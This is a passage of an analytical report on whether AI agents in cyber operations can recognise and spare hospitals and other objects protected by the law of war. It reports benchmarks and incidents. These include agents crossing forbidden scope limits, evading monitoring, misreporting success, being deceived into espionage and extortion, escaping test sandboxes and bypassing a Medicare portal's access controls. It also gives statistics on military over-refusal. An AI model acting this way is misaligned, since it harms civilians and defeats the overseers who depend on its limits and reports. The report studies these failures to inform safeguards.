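A hospital might prefer to show its emblem only to armed forces and hide it from criminals. The July draft allows some kinds of emblem to respond only to selected requests. But an attacker that checks for an emblem undetectably does not identify itself, so the hospital could not know when to show the emblem.

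### False marks

An army could misuse an emblem by putting it on a military server. Linker describes two less obvious misuses: a state might mark the equipment it uses to censor the internet, and a technology company might mark its general infrastructure, by mistake or on purpose, because some protected customers use it. If attackers found many misused emblems, they would stop trusting genuine ones.

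Several safeguards exist against abuse of the emblem. ADEM's logs tie each mark to an organisation, an authority can restrict which addresses the organisation may mark, and states would have a legal duty to suppress abuse once the emblem is part of IHL. Attackers may also judge from a marked system's behaviour whether its emblem is plausible. Most of these measures punish abuse after it happens. An agent that meets a suspicious emblem during an operation should halt and refer it to a human, since ignoring a genuine emblem would be a worse error than halting for a false one.

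### Defensive AI that imitates protected bodies

A software agent might learn to use false marks without anyone instructing it to. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese consider agents that defend military networks and learn by trial and error. If developers reward such an agent for reducing the number of successful attacks, it may discover that law-abiding enemies don't attack the ICRC. Some defensive agents can already set up decoys, so the agent might then make its own network look like the ICRC's. Kwik and Wiese base this argument on what such agents can do and report no case of it happening.

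They conclude that the army would probably be breaking the law even if no human intended or foresaw the deception. Article 38 of Additional Protocol I prohibits improper use of the protective emblems whether or not anyone is deceived, so it should make no difference that the deceived party is another machine. Lawyers disagree about whether digital features such as a domain name or an internet address count as an emblem. Posing as an ordinary civilian network seems to be lawful when done purely for defence, because the law prohibits it mainly as a means to kill, injure or capture.

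Kwik and Wiese recommend that developers train defensive agents not to use protected names, signs and addresses, although combining this with trial-and-error learning is technically difficult. They also recommend that protected organisations adopt secured marks such as ADEM, which they think a defensive agent is extremely unlikely to fake.

The second remedy works only if attackers rely on the secured emblem. Most hospitals will have no emblem for years, so a cautious attacking agent would also spare systems that look medical, and an imitator could exploit that caution. If the attacker spared only systems with signed emblems, imitation would fail, but every unmarked hospital would be exposed. Training defensive agents not to imitate protected bodies avoids this trade-off, so it is the more important remedy.

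### Systems without a mark

Since an unmarked hospital is still protected, an agent that attacked everything without an emblem would be simple to build but unlawful to use. The earlier example of 10,000 systems, 200 of them protected, gives an idea of the numbers. A target check that was right 95 per cent of the time missed 10 protected systems. Suppose that a share of the protected systems carried emblems and that the agent read every one correctly:

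| Share marked | Missed with emblems alone | Missed with emblems and the target check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 180 | 9 |
| 50 per cent | 100 | 5 |
| 90 per cent | 20 | 1 |

Even if nine in ten protected systems carried emblems, an agent that relied only on emblems would miss twice as many protected systems as one that relied only on the target check. An agent that used both would miss far fewer than with either alone, but the emblems would not reduce the 490 false refusals, because lawful targets would still go through the target check. Developers could safely make the check less sensitive for unmarked systems only if nearly every hospital were marked.

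Some systems cannot carry an emblem even if their owners want one. Linker excludes systems that serve both protected and unprotected purposes. Under ADEM's specification, a mark on a domain name covers every service at the addresses behind that name, so a clinic whose website shares an address with a hundred shops could not properly mark its site. In the opening case, the hospital could mark a server with its own address in a commercial data centre, but not one it shared with army logistics.

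The first version is also limited to the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, which cover medical services and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. Many medical charities use their own logos instead. Dams and nuclear power stations have a separate sign, three orange circles, which has no digital version yet, so an agent can't read an emblem on a dam's control system. D'Cunha and Vignati mention digital emblems for these sites and for cultural property only as future possibilities. The IETF draft allows for both, and suggests that someone could also define marks for reservoirs or for substations that supply hospitals.

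Finally, the emblem does nothing against attackers who do not look for it. Anouch Seydtaghia, a journalist who covered the July launch, wrote in a Geneva newsletter that it remains to be seen whether armies and other hackers will respect the emblem. A program can check for an emblem before every action, so the check does not depend on a hurried commander remembering to consult a list. But the state that sends the agent has to build in that step, and no hospital can tell whether it has, because checking is undetectable.

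## Controlled experiments: do language models refuse unlawful targets?

If a system has no digital emblem, whether an agent spares it may depend on the language model that writes the agent's commands. Public chatbots decline many violent requests, and researchers have tested whether similar models follow the law of war. The results depend heavily on how much the model has to work out for itself.

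### How developers train a model to refuse

After its initial training, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it to decline some requests. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Another method, Constitutional AI, relies on written principles instead of thousands of human ratings. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using the principles and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revised answers. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) names Constitutional AI and a similar approach, Deliberative Alignment, as ways to build detailed safety policies into training. A developer could add the rules on hospitals to such a policy.

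These methods change how likely a model is to refuse, but they don't install a rule it must obey. The model may not extend what it learned to requests unlike its training examples. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) reviews research showing that refusal rates vary with the wording and language of a request. Trained refusals can also fail when someone deliberately tries to overcome them.

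A model in a conversation refuses through text alone, but an agent refuses only if it does not run the command. A model can write an objection and still include the command in the same reply.

### Direct requests for help with violations

Mavi and colleagues asked eight models for help with plain violations of IHL, using 322 requests based on the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary law. In one request, they asked which weapons cause the most damage regardless of harm to civilians. The models answered each request separately, with no follow-up, and three language models then voted on whether each response was a refusal.

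Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 322 requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o each refused about 99 per cent, and three other models refused between 93 and 95 per cent. Mistral Large had the lowest rate, 88.8 per cent, and failed to refuse 36 requests. These rates are high, but the unlawful aim of the requests was obvious. The requests also covered subjects such as torture and the treatment of prisoners, so the rates do not show how often a model would refuse to target a hospital.

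Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every unlawful request but answered only 65.5 per cent of the harmless ones. When Mavi and colleagues added an instruction listing what IHL and human rights law forbid and require, the model answered 94.4 per cent of the harmless requests and still refused at least 98.4 per cent of the unlawful ones.

The instruction also made the refusals more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave reasons in response to 98 per cent of the unlawful requests with the instruction, up from a quarter without it. The instruction worked much less well for o3-mini, which went from 8 per cent to 32 per cent. Reasons would help an operator who has to review hundreds of halts, because "this database appears to hold patient records" is quicker to check than "I can't help with that".

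When a request combined an unlawful aim with a programming task, some models objected in words but still returned part of the code. Mavi and colleagues describe this problem but do not report how often it occurred. It would matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because the surrounding program might run the code and ignore the objection. The paper *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls the models' refusals encouraging but fragile.

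Models know much of the law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Their average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent, compared with about 33 for guessing among the three options. One question described an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer restated the proportionality rule. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive in a particular attack.

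### Choosing targets in simulated wars

Simulated wars test whether models apply the law when nobody asks them to break it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each country could choose three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which included strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets.

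All three models struck civilian targets. Llama did so in about two thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. Llama averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per run, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 0.9. A run allowed up to 252 actions, so these strikes were a small share of the total. But the menu labelled the targets plainly, for example as a civilian hospital or a refugee camp, so the models did not have to work out which ones were civilian.

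Strikes on dual-use targets such as power facilities, bridges and railway stations were far more common, at 15 to 17 per run. Drinkall treats these as legally ambiguous because each might be lawful depending on the facts.

The models' strikes also became more dangerous to civilians as the conflict went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These numbers are rough, because every strike on a hospital counts as 210 deaths. Still, the trend suggests that testing only an agent's first few steps may make it look safer than it is.

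Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged violence, since half the actions on it were strikes. The experiment also had no human players for comparison. It is therefore better evidence that models differ from one another than that any of them is worse than a human commander.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required models to work out more for themselves. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed, and asked each model to draft a plan of action for each scenario. The legal problems included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected facilities. Experts in military law turned the rules into checklists, which three language models used to score the plans.

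| Models | Complied with the law | Mentioned the legal limits that applied | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85–92% | 83–90% | 8–18% |
| Three large open models | 76–82% | 70–78% | 3–5% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31–39% | 25–30% | 1–2% |

Attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent of all violations. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Li and colleagues conclude that models mostly break the law because they fail to notice that it applies, since the models that mentioned more legal limits also complied more often. A stronger model would probably do better on both counts anyway, so this correlation is not conclusive. Better support comes from a test in which five of the models reasoned explicitly before answering. Their compliance rose by 2.5 to 5.5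 percentage points, although their tactical plans hardly improved.

The poor results of the small models matter for cyber operations because an agent in an isolated network cannot consult a large model in a data centre. It may have to run on whatever computer it has reached. Developers can compress a model to make it fit, but compression reduced compliance even further, from 31 to 7.5 per cent for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B.

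An agent inside an enemy network will also have incomplete and contradictory information. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the tactical information with conflicting reports, the best model's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models tended to pick one version and follow it instead of becoming more cautious. The score does not measure legality, but this tendency conflicts with the legal rule that, in case of doubt, a normally civilian object is presumed to be civilian.

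Refusals correlated more with a scenario's subject than with its legality. The three leading commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, though these were just as violent. Li and colleagues go further and describe refusal and compliance as completely unrelated. Their figures do not support this, since the three models that refused most often also complied most often.

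Small differences between models in WARBENCH mean little. The three models that scored the plans were also among the nine tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, language models using the checklists agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time on average.

Other simulations show that instructions and single test runs can be unreliable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 models, in which simulated agents disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which models made different decisions when researchers reworded a simulated crisis or ran it again. One test in which an agent spares a hospital therefore may not predict what it will do in the next.

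### Refusing lawful military requests

Armed forces have reason to worry about the opposite error. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that models were likely to refuse. Software searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, and a language model then checked whether each flagged answer was really a refusal.

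Among the public models, DeepSeek R1 refused the fewest questions (25.8 per cent) and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused the most (98.2 per cent). Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1 per cent and GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 per cent. Some models also gave evasive answers, in up to 21.3 per cent of cases.

The veterans deliberately chose sensitive questions, so these rates do not describe ordinary military work. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models refuse too much. FitzGerald and colleagues did not publish the veterans' questions, so outsiders cannot check whether a model had good reason to refuse some of them.

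In ARMOR 2025, by contrast, no model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions. Johns and colleagues had screened out violent content so that keywords would not trigger refusals. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7 per cent of the veterans' questions but answered 94.3 per cent of ARMOR 2025's multiple-choice questions correctly. A low rate of false refusals on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to soldiers' practical questions.

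Neither test measures how often an agent wrongly spares a lawful target, because the models answered questions and did not act on systems. An agent using a model that refused nearly everything military might reject the mission in the opening case at the outset. That would protect the hospital but make the agent useless, and its operators would probably switch to a model that refused less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more helpful and still refused nearly all unlawful requests, which suggests that developers do not have to choose between the two errors. However, this is only one model, and the requests were easy to classify.

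### Keeping to limits over a long task

An agent's operators can tell it which systems to avoid instead of relying on it to recognise protected ones. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents obey such limits. The researchers, who work for the security company dreadnode, built 30 security tasks in isolated test environments. The agent could reach each task's goal only by doing something its instructions prohibited, such as entering a system outside the agreed area.

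Eight models attempted each task with and without the limits, for a total of 2,160 runs. The runs without limits measured skill, which matters because an agent too weak to reach a forbidden system will appear to obey the limits. In the 1,440 runs with limits, an agent that submitted a secret code from the forbidden area had certainly broken the rules. A language model read the records of the other runs to find agents that had crossed the limit without submitting the code.

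| Model | Completed the task when it had no limits | Stayed within the limits when it had them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 34% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 68% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 55% |
| GLM 5.2 | 54% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 44% | 61% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12% | 87% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12% | 76% |

Agents crossed the limits in 558 runs, or 39 per cent. The two most obedient models were also the least skilled, so they may have scored well partly because they could not reach the forbidden systems. But skill does not explain all the differences in obedience, because Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and obeyed twice as often.

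The true rates of obedience are probably somewhat higher. An expert checked 50 of the runs that the language model had flagged and found no violation in 14 of them. After correcting for this, Caldwell and colleagues estimate that the models stayed within the limits in 38 to 96 per cent of runs.

In 46 runs, the agent obtained the forbidden code but never submitted it. In a recurring pattern, the agent detected that it had gone beyond what was allowed and spent the rest of the run looking for a permitted route. If the target were a hospital, this would often be too late, because the agent would already have intruded on a medical system.

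Caldwell and colleagues also compared a casual message with a formal document listing what was in and out of bounds, and found no significant difference in violations. Rewriting a restriction as a formal order may therefore do little to make an agent obey it.

The tasks put the agents under unusual pressure, since an agent that obeyed the limits would fail its task. An agent with a permitted route to its goal would probably cross the limits less often. But a real operation could create the same conflict, for example if the only route to an army server ran through a hospital's network.

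ScopeBench measures rule-keeping in general, not respect for protected objects. An agent that always kept to the limits in its instructions might still wipe a blood bank's server because it did not realise what the server was for.

Tests for cheating are even less relevant to protected objects. NIST, the US standards agency, looks for cases in which an agent solves a task using information it was not meant to have, which has little to do with whom the agent harms.

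Rule-breaking also occurs in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 per cent and severe misreporting of success in about 2 per cent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Misreporting would be a particular problem for restrictions, because a commander may have only the agent's own report of which systems it spared.

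### When the order does not mention a hospital

If an operator tells an agent to delete a hospital's patient records, the request itself reveals the violation, and the results of Mavi and colleagues suggest that most models would refuse. But in the opening case, the order to disable the army's delivery servers is lawful. The agent divides the work into steps, such as finding the servers and working out what each one does, and none mentions a hospital. The only warning may be a few file names among hundreds of lines of other text.

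To spare the server, the agent has to notice those names, recognize that they may indicate a protected system, and stop before its next command. Training a model to decline harmful requests does not necessarily teach it to look for such signs.

A rough calculation shows how the errors combine. Suppose an agent notices 90 per cent of the protected systems it meets, which is about how often the best model in WARBENCH mentioned the legal limits that applied. Of the 200 protected systems in the earlier example, it would notice 180. The number it spares then depends on how reliably it halts:

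| How often it halts after noticing | Protected systems spared | Protected systems missed or attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 180 | 20 |
| 99%, about the refusal rate of the stronger models in direct requests | 178 | 22 |
| 70%, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.8 kept to its limits in ScopeBench | 126 | 74 |

If agents halted as reliably as chatbots refuse, further refusal training could save only two more systems, and better recognition of protected systems would help far more. If they behaved as they did in ScopeBench, failure to halt would be the larger problem. The calculation cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because its figures come from different models and tests. But a model with a 99 per cent refusal rate in conversation could still attack many protected systems as an agent. A small model that noticed only 30 per cent of the 200 protected systems would attack the other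 140, even if it halted whenever it noticed one.

Developers could reduce the problem by adding a separate target check that asks a model only whether the system might be medical, so that the model does not have to spot the warning while pursuing another goal. Li and colleagues suggest the simpler step of instructing the model to list three critical IHL constraints before recommending an action. Their results with explicit reasoning suggest that this would help by only a few percentage points.

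### The experiment nobody has published

No public experiment puts an agent in a simulated network with marked and unmarked protected systems and records which ones it spares. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) points out that most tests of autonomous security agents measure whether the agent completes a task, not whether it was authorised to take each step. ScopeBench comes closest, but its limits are modelled on a client contract, and the agents did not have to work out which systems the law protects.

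In a controlled experiment, testers would build a closed network of systems whose legal status they knew. It would contain hospital servers with and without a digital emblem, ordinary military servers, a server shared by a clinic and an army unit, and a few misleading cases, such as a military server with a false emblem. The agent would receive a lawful task that did not mention hospitals.

Testers could then measure, on the same network, how often an agent fails to recognize protected systems and how often it refuses lawful targets, which none of the published experiments does. They would also record whether the agent stopped before or after entering a hospital's server. They would have to judge the outcome by what happened to the servers, because an agent may object in words and act anyway.

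Each agent would also need to attempt the task without restrictions, as in ScopeBench, so that testers could tell restraint from lack of skill. Repeating the test with a restriction in the model, in the surrounding program and in both would show which arrangement protects the most systems. Testers could also move patient records onto a military server halfway through a run. An agent that had correctly identified the server as a lawful target would then have to notice the change and stop, as Article 57 requires of human attackers.

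## Operations on record: what malware and AI agents spared and hit

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest substitute is the history of real operations. This evidence is imperfect because most of the attackers were criminals or spies with no interest in the law of war, and in the most recent cases AI agents went beyond their tasks with no attacker directing them. But each case gives some idea of how well a limit built into software holds up on networks its developers don't control.

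### Stuxnet

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel. It copied itself from one computer to the next without outside instructions. *Limiting viral spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) uses published analyses of its code to identify its limits. Before interfering with any machinery, the malware checked for a specific type of industrial controller attached to equipment that was running the way the plant's centrifuges ran. If it did not find that combination, it did no damage. It was also programmed to deactivate after 24 June 2012.

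Its makers apparently also wanted it to stay inside the plant, but it spread beyond it. An insider carried the first version in by hand. For a later version, the makers infected five outside contractors who worked at Natanz, and the malware passed from them to their other customers. It reached more than 100,000 computers worldwide, including some at the oil company Chevron. Kaminska and colleagues think this spread was very probably unintended. They also find that the malware destroyed nothing outside Natanz, because its equipment check worked everywhere it spread. The expiry date helped less, because researchers had discovered the malware two years before that date.

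The makers knew the plant and could write the equipment check to match it, but containment depended on what contractors did with their computers. Developers of an autonomous agent would face a similar problem, because they can decide what the agent must find before it deletes anything but cannot foresee every connection out of the network it enters.

Lawyers who discuss built-in limits often cite Stuxnet because it is the clearest real case of software that distinguished its target from everything else without supervision. Jeremy Richmond analysed it under the law of armed conflict and concluded that its designers clearly intended to comply. Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism chief, said it felt "written by or governed by a team of Washington lawyers". These judgements are hypothetical, because there was no armed conflict and so IHL did not apply. The target also made compliance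 easier, since Article 56 protects nuclear stations that generate electricity, but Natanz only enriches uranium.

Opinio Juris' *Could Deploying Stuxnet be a War Crime?* (2011) raised the objection that malware found in civilian control systems worldwide may fail the test of distinction. Most published state definitions of "attack" require at least some loss of function, so an infection that changes nothing would probably not count as one. The rule for hospitals is stricter, because it also forbids undue interference. Hospital staff could still spend days finding and removing an inactive copy from a computer. Kaminska and colleagues note that Stuxnet's makers left the stray copies in place, although they could probably have deleted them.

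Stuxnet is also a poor model for most operations. Its makers targeted a single plant whose equipment stayed in place, and hardly any other site in the world would have matched their description of it. Their insider visited the plant several times to record how its systems were configured, and they revised the code several times before releasing it. In the opening case, by contrast, the agent has to find servers that nobody has described to it. Planners who could describe the right server in that much detail would hardly need an agent that chooses its own steps.

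Stuxnet did not have to recognise anything as protected. It spared hospitals, like other sites, because they did not have the centrifuges it targeted. This is good evidence that target profiles can work, but almost no evidence about agents that must identify a hospital among similar systems.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two pieces of malware released in 2017 had no such check. WannaCry, which Britain and the United States attribute to North Korea, began to spread on 12 May and locked computers for ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) puts the total at more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was not a specific target, but the malware affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England:

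| Effect in England | Number |
|---|---|
| Trusts locked out of devices | 34 |
| Trusts disrupted without being infected | 46 |
| General practices infected | 595 |
| Cancelled appointments that NHS England identified | 6,912 |
| Cancelled appointments in total, as an estimate | about 19,500 |
| Emergency departments that had to divert patients | 5 |

Nobody recorded how many patients the emergency departments diverted or how many general practice appointments were lost. Even a government with full access to its own hospitals in peacetime could only estimate the harm. An attacker who had to forecast such harm for a proportionality assessment would know much less.

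Some of the 46 trusts that escaped infection still shut down their email and other systems as a precaution and went back to pen and paper. Malware that does nothing harmful inside a hospital can therefore disrupt it, because the staff cannot know that it will stay harmless. A limit like Stuxnet's, which governs only the damaging step, would not prevent this. To protect a hospital's work, a restriction has to keep the agent off the hospital's network.

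WannaCry stopped locking computers that evening, when a security researcher activated a kill switch in its code. Nayak and colleagues describe the switch as an accidental leftover from debugging, so it is no evidence of restraint, but it shows how much the timing of a halt matters. Some infected NHS bodies were never locked out because the switch was already active. It did not help those locked out that morning, and two hospitals were still diverting patients on 16 May.

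NotPetya followed in June. It looked like ransomware, but it destroyed data irreversibly. The United States and Britain identify its operators as Russian military intelligence. The operators put it into an update of accounting software that organisations across Ukraine use to file taxes. From there it spread through the networks of international companies. Nayak and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 billion dollars in damage across 65 countries. The shipping company Maersk alone lost 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers.

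NotPetya also hit hospitals. When the US Justice Department charged six Russian officers in October 2020, it described the effects on Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals and dozens of other sites. Heritage Valley lost its computer systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month. It also lost access to patient histories and laboratory records.

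The attackers had information that could have spared some hospitals in Ukraine, though not in Pennsylvania. According to Kaminska and colleagues, the tampered software collected the official registration number of each Ukrainian organisation that installed it, apparently because the attackers wanted to know exactly whom they had reached. These numbers identify Ukrainian hospitals more directly than the network labels researchers have to use, but the malware did not use them to limit the attack.

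Kaminska and colleagues propose a rule for operations like these, which IHL does not cover or may not cover. States would review the design of an automated operation before launching it, and the operation would be unacceptable if the malware could not tell its target from other systems before doing damage. Stuxnet passes this test and NotPetya fails. The rule would stop uncontrolled damage, but it deliberately does not separate lawful targets from unlawful ones, so an agent that followed only this rule could still attack a protected object, such as a hospital, if it hit only that target.

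### Ransomware gangs and their exclusions

Criminals have tried to exclude both countries and hospitals, which gives researchers something like a natural experiment.

Many Russian-speaking gangs designed their malware to spare certain countries. Before encrypting anything, it checked the computer's language settings and stopped if they pointed to Russia or certain neighbouring states. The gangs did this because, as the journalist Brian Krebs explained on Krebs on Security in May 2021, police in those countries generally left them alone as long as no local victim complained. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the check failed, but gangs kept using it for years, which suggests it worked well enough for them.

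The gangs mostly made promises about hospitals. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the news site BleepingComputer asked several of them whether they would spare health services. The gang behind the DoppelPaymer ransomware replied that it tried to avoid hospitals and would unlock a hospital's files for free if it hit one by mistake.

Six months later, attackers encrypted 30 servers at the University Hospital in Düsseldorf. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has listed this among DoppelPaymer's most serious attacks. DatacenterDynamics' *Patient dies after German hospital IT systems were hacked* reports that the attackers addressed their ransom note to Heinrich Heine University, to which the hospital belongs, and had probably meant to attack only the university. When the police told them they had hit a hospital, the attackers dropped their demand and handed over a decryption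 key.

By then an ambulance had taken a critically ill woman to Wuppertal, about 32 kilometres away, instead of Düsseldorf. According to SecurityWeek, doctors could not start treating her for an hour, and she died. Several newspapers reported that hers was possibly the first death caused by a cyber attack, and prosecutors opened an inquiry into negligent homicide.

Markus Hartmann, the chief public prosecutor in Cologne, concluded instead that the woman was so ill that she would have died whichever hospital had admitted her. "The delay was of no relevance to the final outcome," he said. Prosecutors had consulted doctors, ordered an autopsy and reconstructed the night minute by minute, according to a Wired report cited in Schneier's *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (2020). Fortune's *Ransomware did not lead to a woman's death in Germany* (2020) corrected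 the earlier reports based on the prosecutors' findings.

The attack was still dangerous, because this finding depended on how ill one patient was, which the attackers could not have known. The attack might have harmed a patient with a treatable emergency that night. The key also did not restore the hospital's systems at once. *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, a case summary by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), records that the hospital could work at only half its usual capacity while experts decrypted its systems. Hundreds of appointments were delayed or moved.

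The gang's mistake is predictable from studies of network ownership, because a teaching hospital can easily be identified only by its university's name. The gang learned of the mistake only because the police could contact it. A hospital or anyone else who objected might have no way to reach an agent working alone inside an enemy network.

Ransomware hit the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto on the evening of 18 December 2022. The hospital used backup procedures, and Dark Reading's *Holiday Spirit?* reports that some patients waited longer for diagnosis or treatment. On 31 December the LockBit gang apologised and offered a free decryption tool. It said it had expelled a partner for breaking its rules. *LockBit 3.0 gives Sick Kids free decryptor* (2022) notes that the gang did not explain why this had taken 13 days. The tool was of limited use by then, because SickKids had already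 restored more than 60 per cent of its priority systems by 1 January. The hospital was still assessing whether to use the tool.

LockBit rented its malware to partners, who chose the victims, carried out the attacks and gave the gang a fifth of the proceeds. Its hospital rule was therefore a term of business that each partner had to apply. According to Security Affairs, the rule banned encrypting systems where the damage could cause deaths, but teiss' *LockBit apologises for ransomware attack on SickKids, releases free decryptor* quotes a clause that allowed partners to attack medical institutions "very carefully and selectively". The gang did not enforce the rule consistently, since HotHardware's *LockBit Ransomware Gang Issues Rare Apology For Attacking SickKids Hospital* notes that other hospitals hit with LockBit still received ransom demands.

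Excluding a country was easier than excluding hospitals in almost every respect:

| | Excluding a country | Sparing hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rule was | In the malware itself | In a public promise or the terms for partners |
| Evidence that it applied | The computer's language settings | No standard sign; someone had to find out whose system it was |
| Price of breaking it | Trouble with the police at home | Bad publicity and more attention from foreign police |
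| Price of keeping it | Few ransoms lost | Ransoms lost from victims under great pressure to pay |

All of these differences favoured the country rule, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. A machine-readable emblem would have given the gangs a reliable way to identify hospitals, since a program can check an emblem as easily as a language setting. But the gangs also had much less to lose by hitting a hospital than by breaking the country rule, and an emblem would not change that. A state that wants its agents to spare hospitals would have to put the check in the software, as the gangs did for countries, and give its operators a reason to leave it switched on.

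### Two campaigns run with AI in 2025

By 2025, attackers had begun using language models for much of their work. Anthropic reported in August of that year that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare bodies, emergency services, government offices and religious institutions. Besides writing code, Claude helped decide which data to take, analysed victims' finances to set the ransom, and drafted the demands.

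The restrictions in place were Anthropic's rules of use and the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and neither prevented the campaign. Anthropic's account does not suggest that the operator had told the agent to avoid hospitals. The model was reading the stolen files, so it probably had ample evidence of what kind of organisation they came from. But knowing that a target is a healthcare body does not protect it unless the agent has a rule to stop when it recognises one. Anthropic closed the accounts, built a classifier to detect this kind of activity and shared information about the attack with the authorities.

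In November 2025 Anthropic described a larger operation by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group used Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

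Refusal training failed here because the operators deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Each task looked like ordinary security testing, much as the steps in the opening case would look like ordinary work on a military network. The model also overstated its results, sometimes reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as secret. Such errors are a nuisance to an attacker, but an agent prone to them could also fabricate evidence that a server belongs to an army.

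Anthropic closed the group's accounts over about ten days as it traced the operation, notified the affected organisations and improved its detection. In both campaigns, the limit that finally worked was Anthropic's ability to cut off access to the model, which ran on the company's computers. This limit was outside the agent and the operators' control. An armed force that ran a model on its own machines would have no outside party able to cut off access, so its own commanders would have to notice the problem and stop the agent.

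### Agents that strayed in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had asked it to attack anything. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that it was researching the cost of public healthcare, and the portal publishes such figures for the public. But Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that the agent also bypassed the portal's access controls and reached files that were not public.

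OpenAI says that the model saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said in September that the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining at the time. Neither found evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may have been affected.

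The portal held statistics rather than patient files, and it was not a hospital. In a war it would be a civilian object, but reading statistics from it would hardly count as an attack. The case is still relevant because the agent could hardly have missed that it was dealing with a public health body, given that the subject was health costs, yet it treated the access controls as an obstacle to its research task. A military agent on an urgent mission would have stronger reasons to do the same.

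Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the intrusion about two months later, in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and tests after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, in an email to a public inbox. Government staff read the email the next day and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency responsible for cyber security, four days after that. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

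A delay that long would make it impossible to carry out the duty under Article 57 to cancel an attack on a protected target, because the people in charge learned nothing until long after the agent had finished. If the agent had been deleting files instead of reading them, the files would have been gone for weeks by the time those people found out.

The Medicare breach was one of a series. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The restriction that failed in these cases was the isolation of the test environment, and isolation had also failed in Stuxnet. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies.

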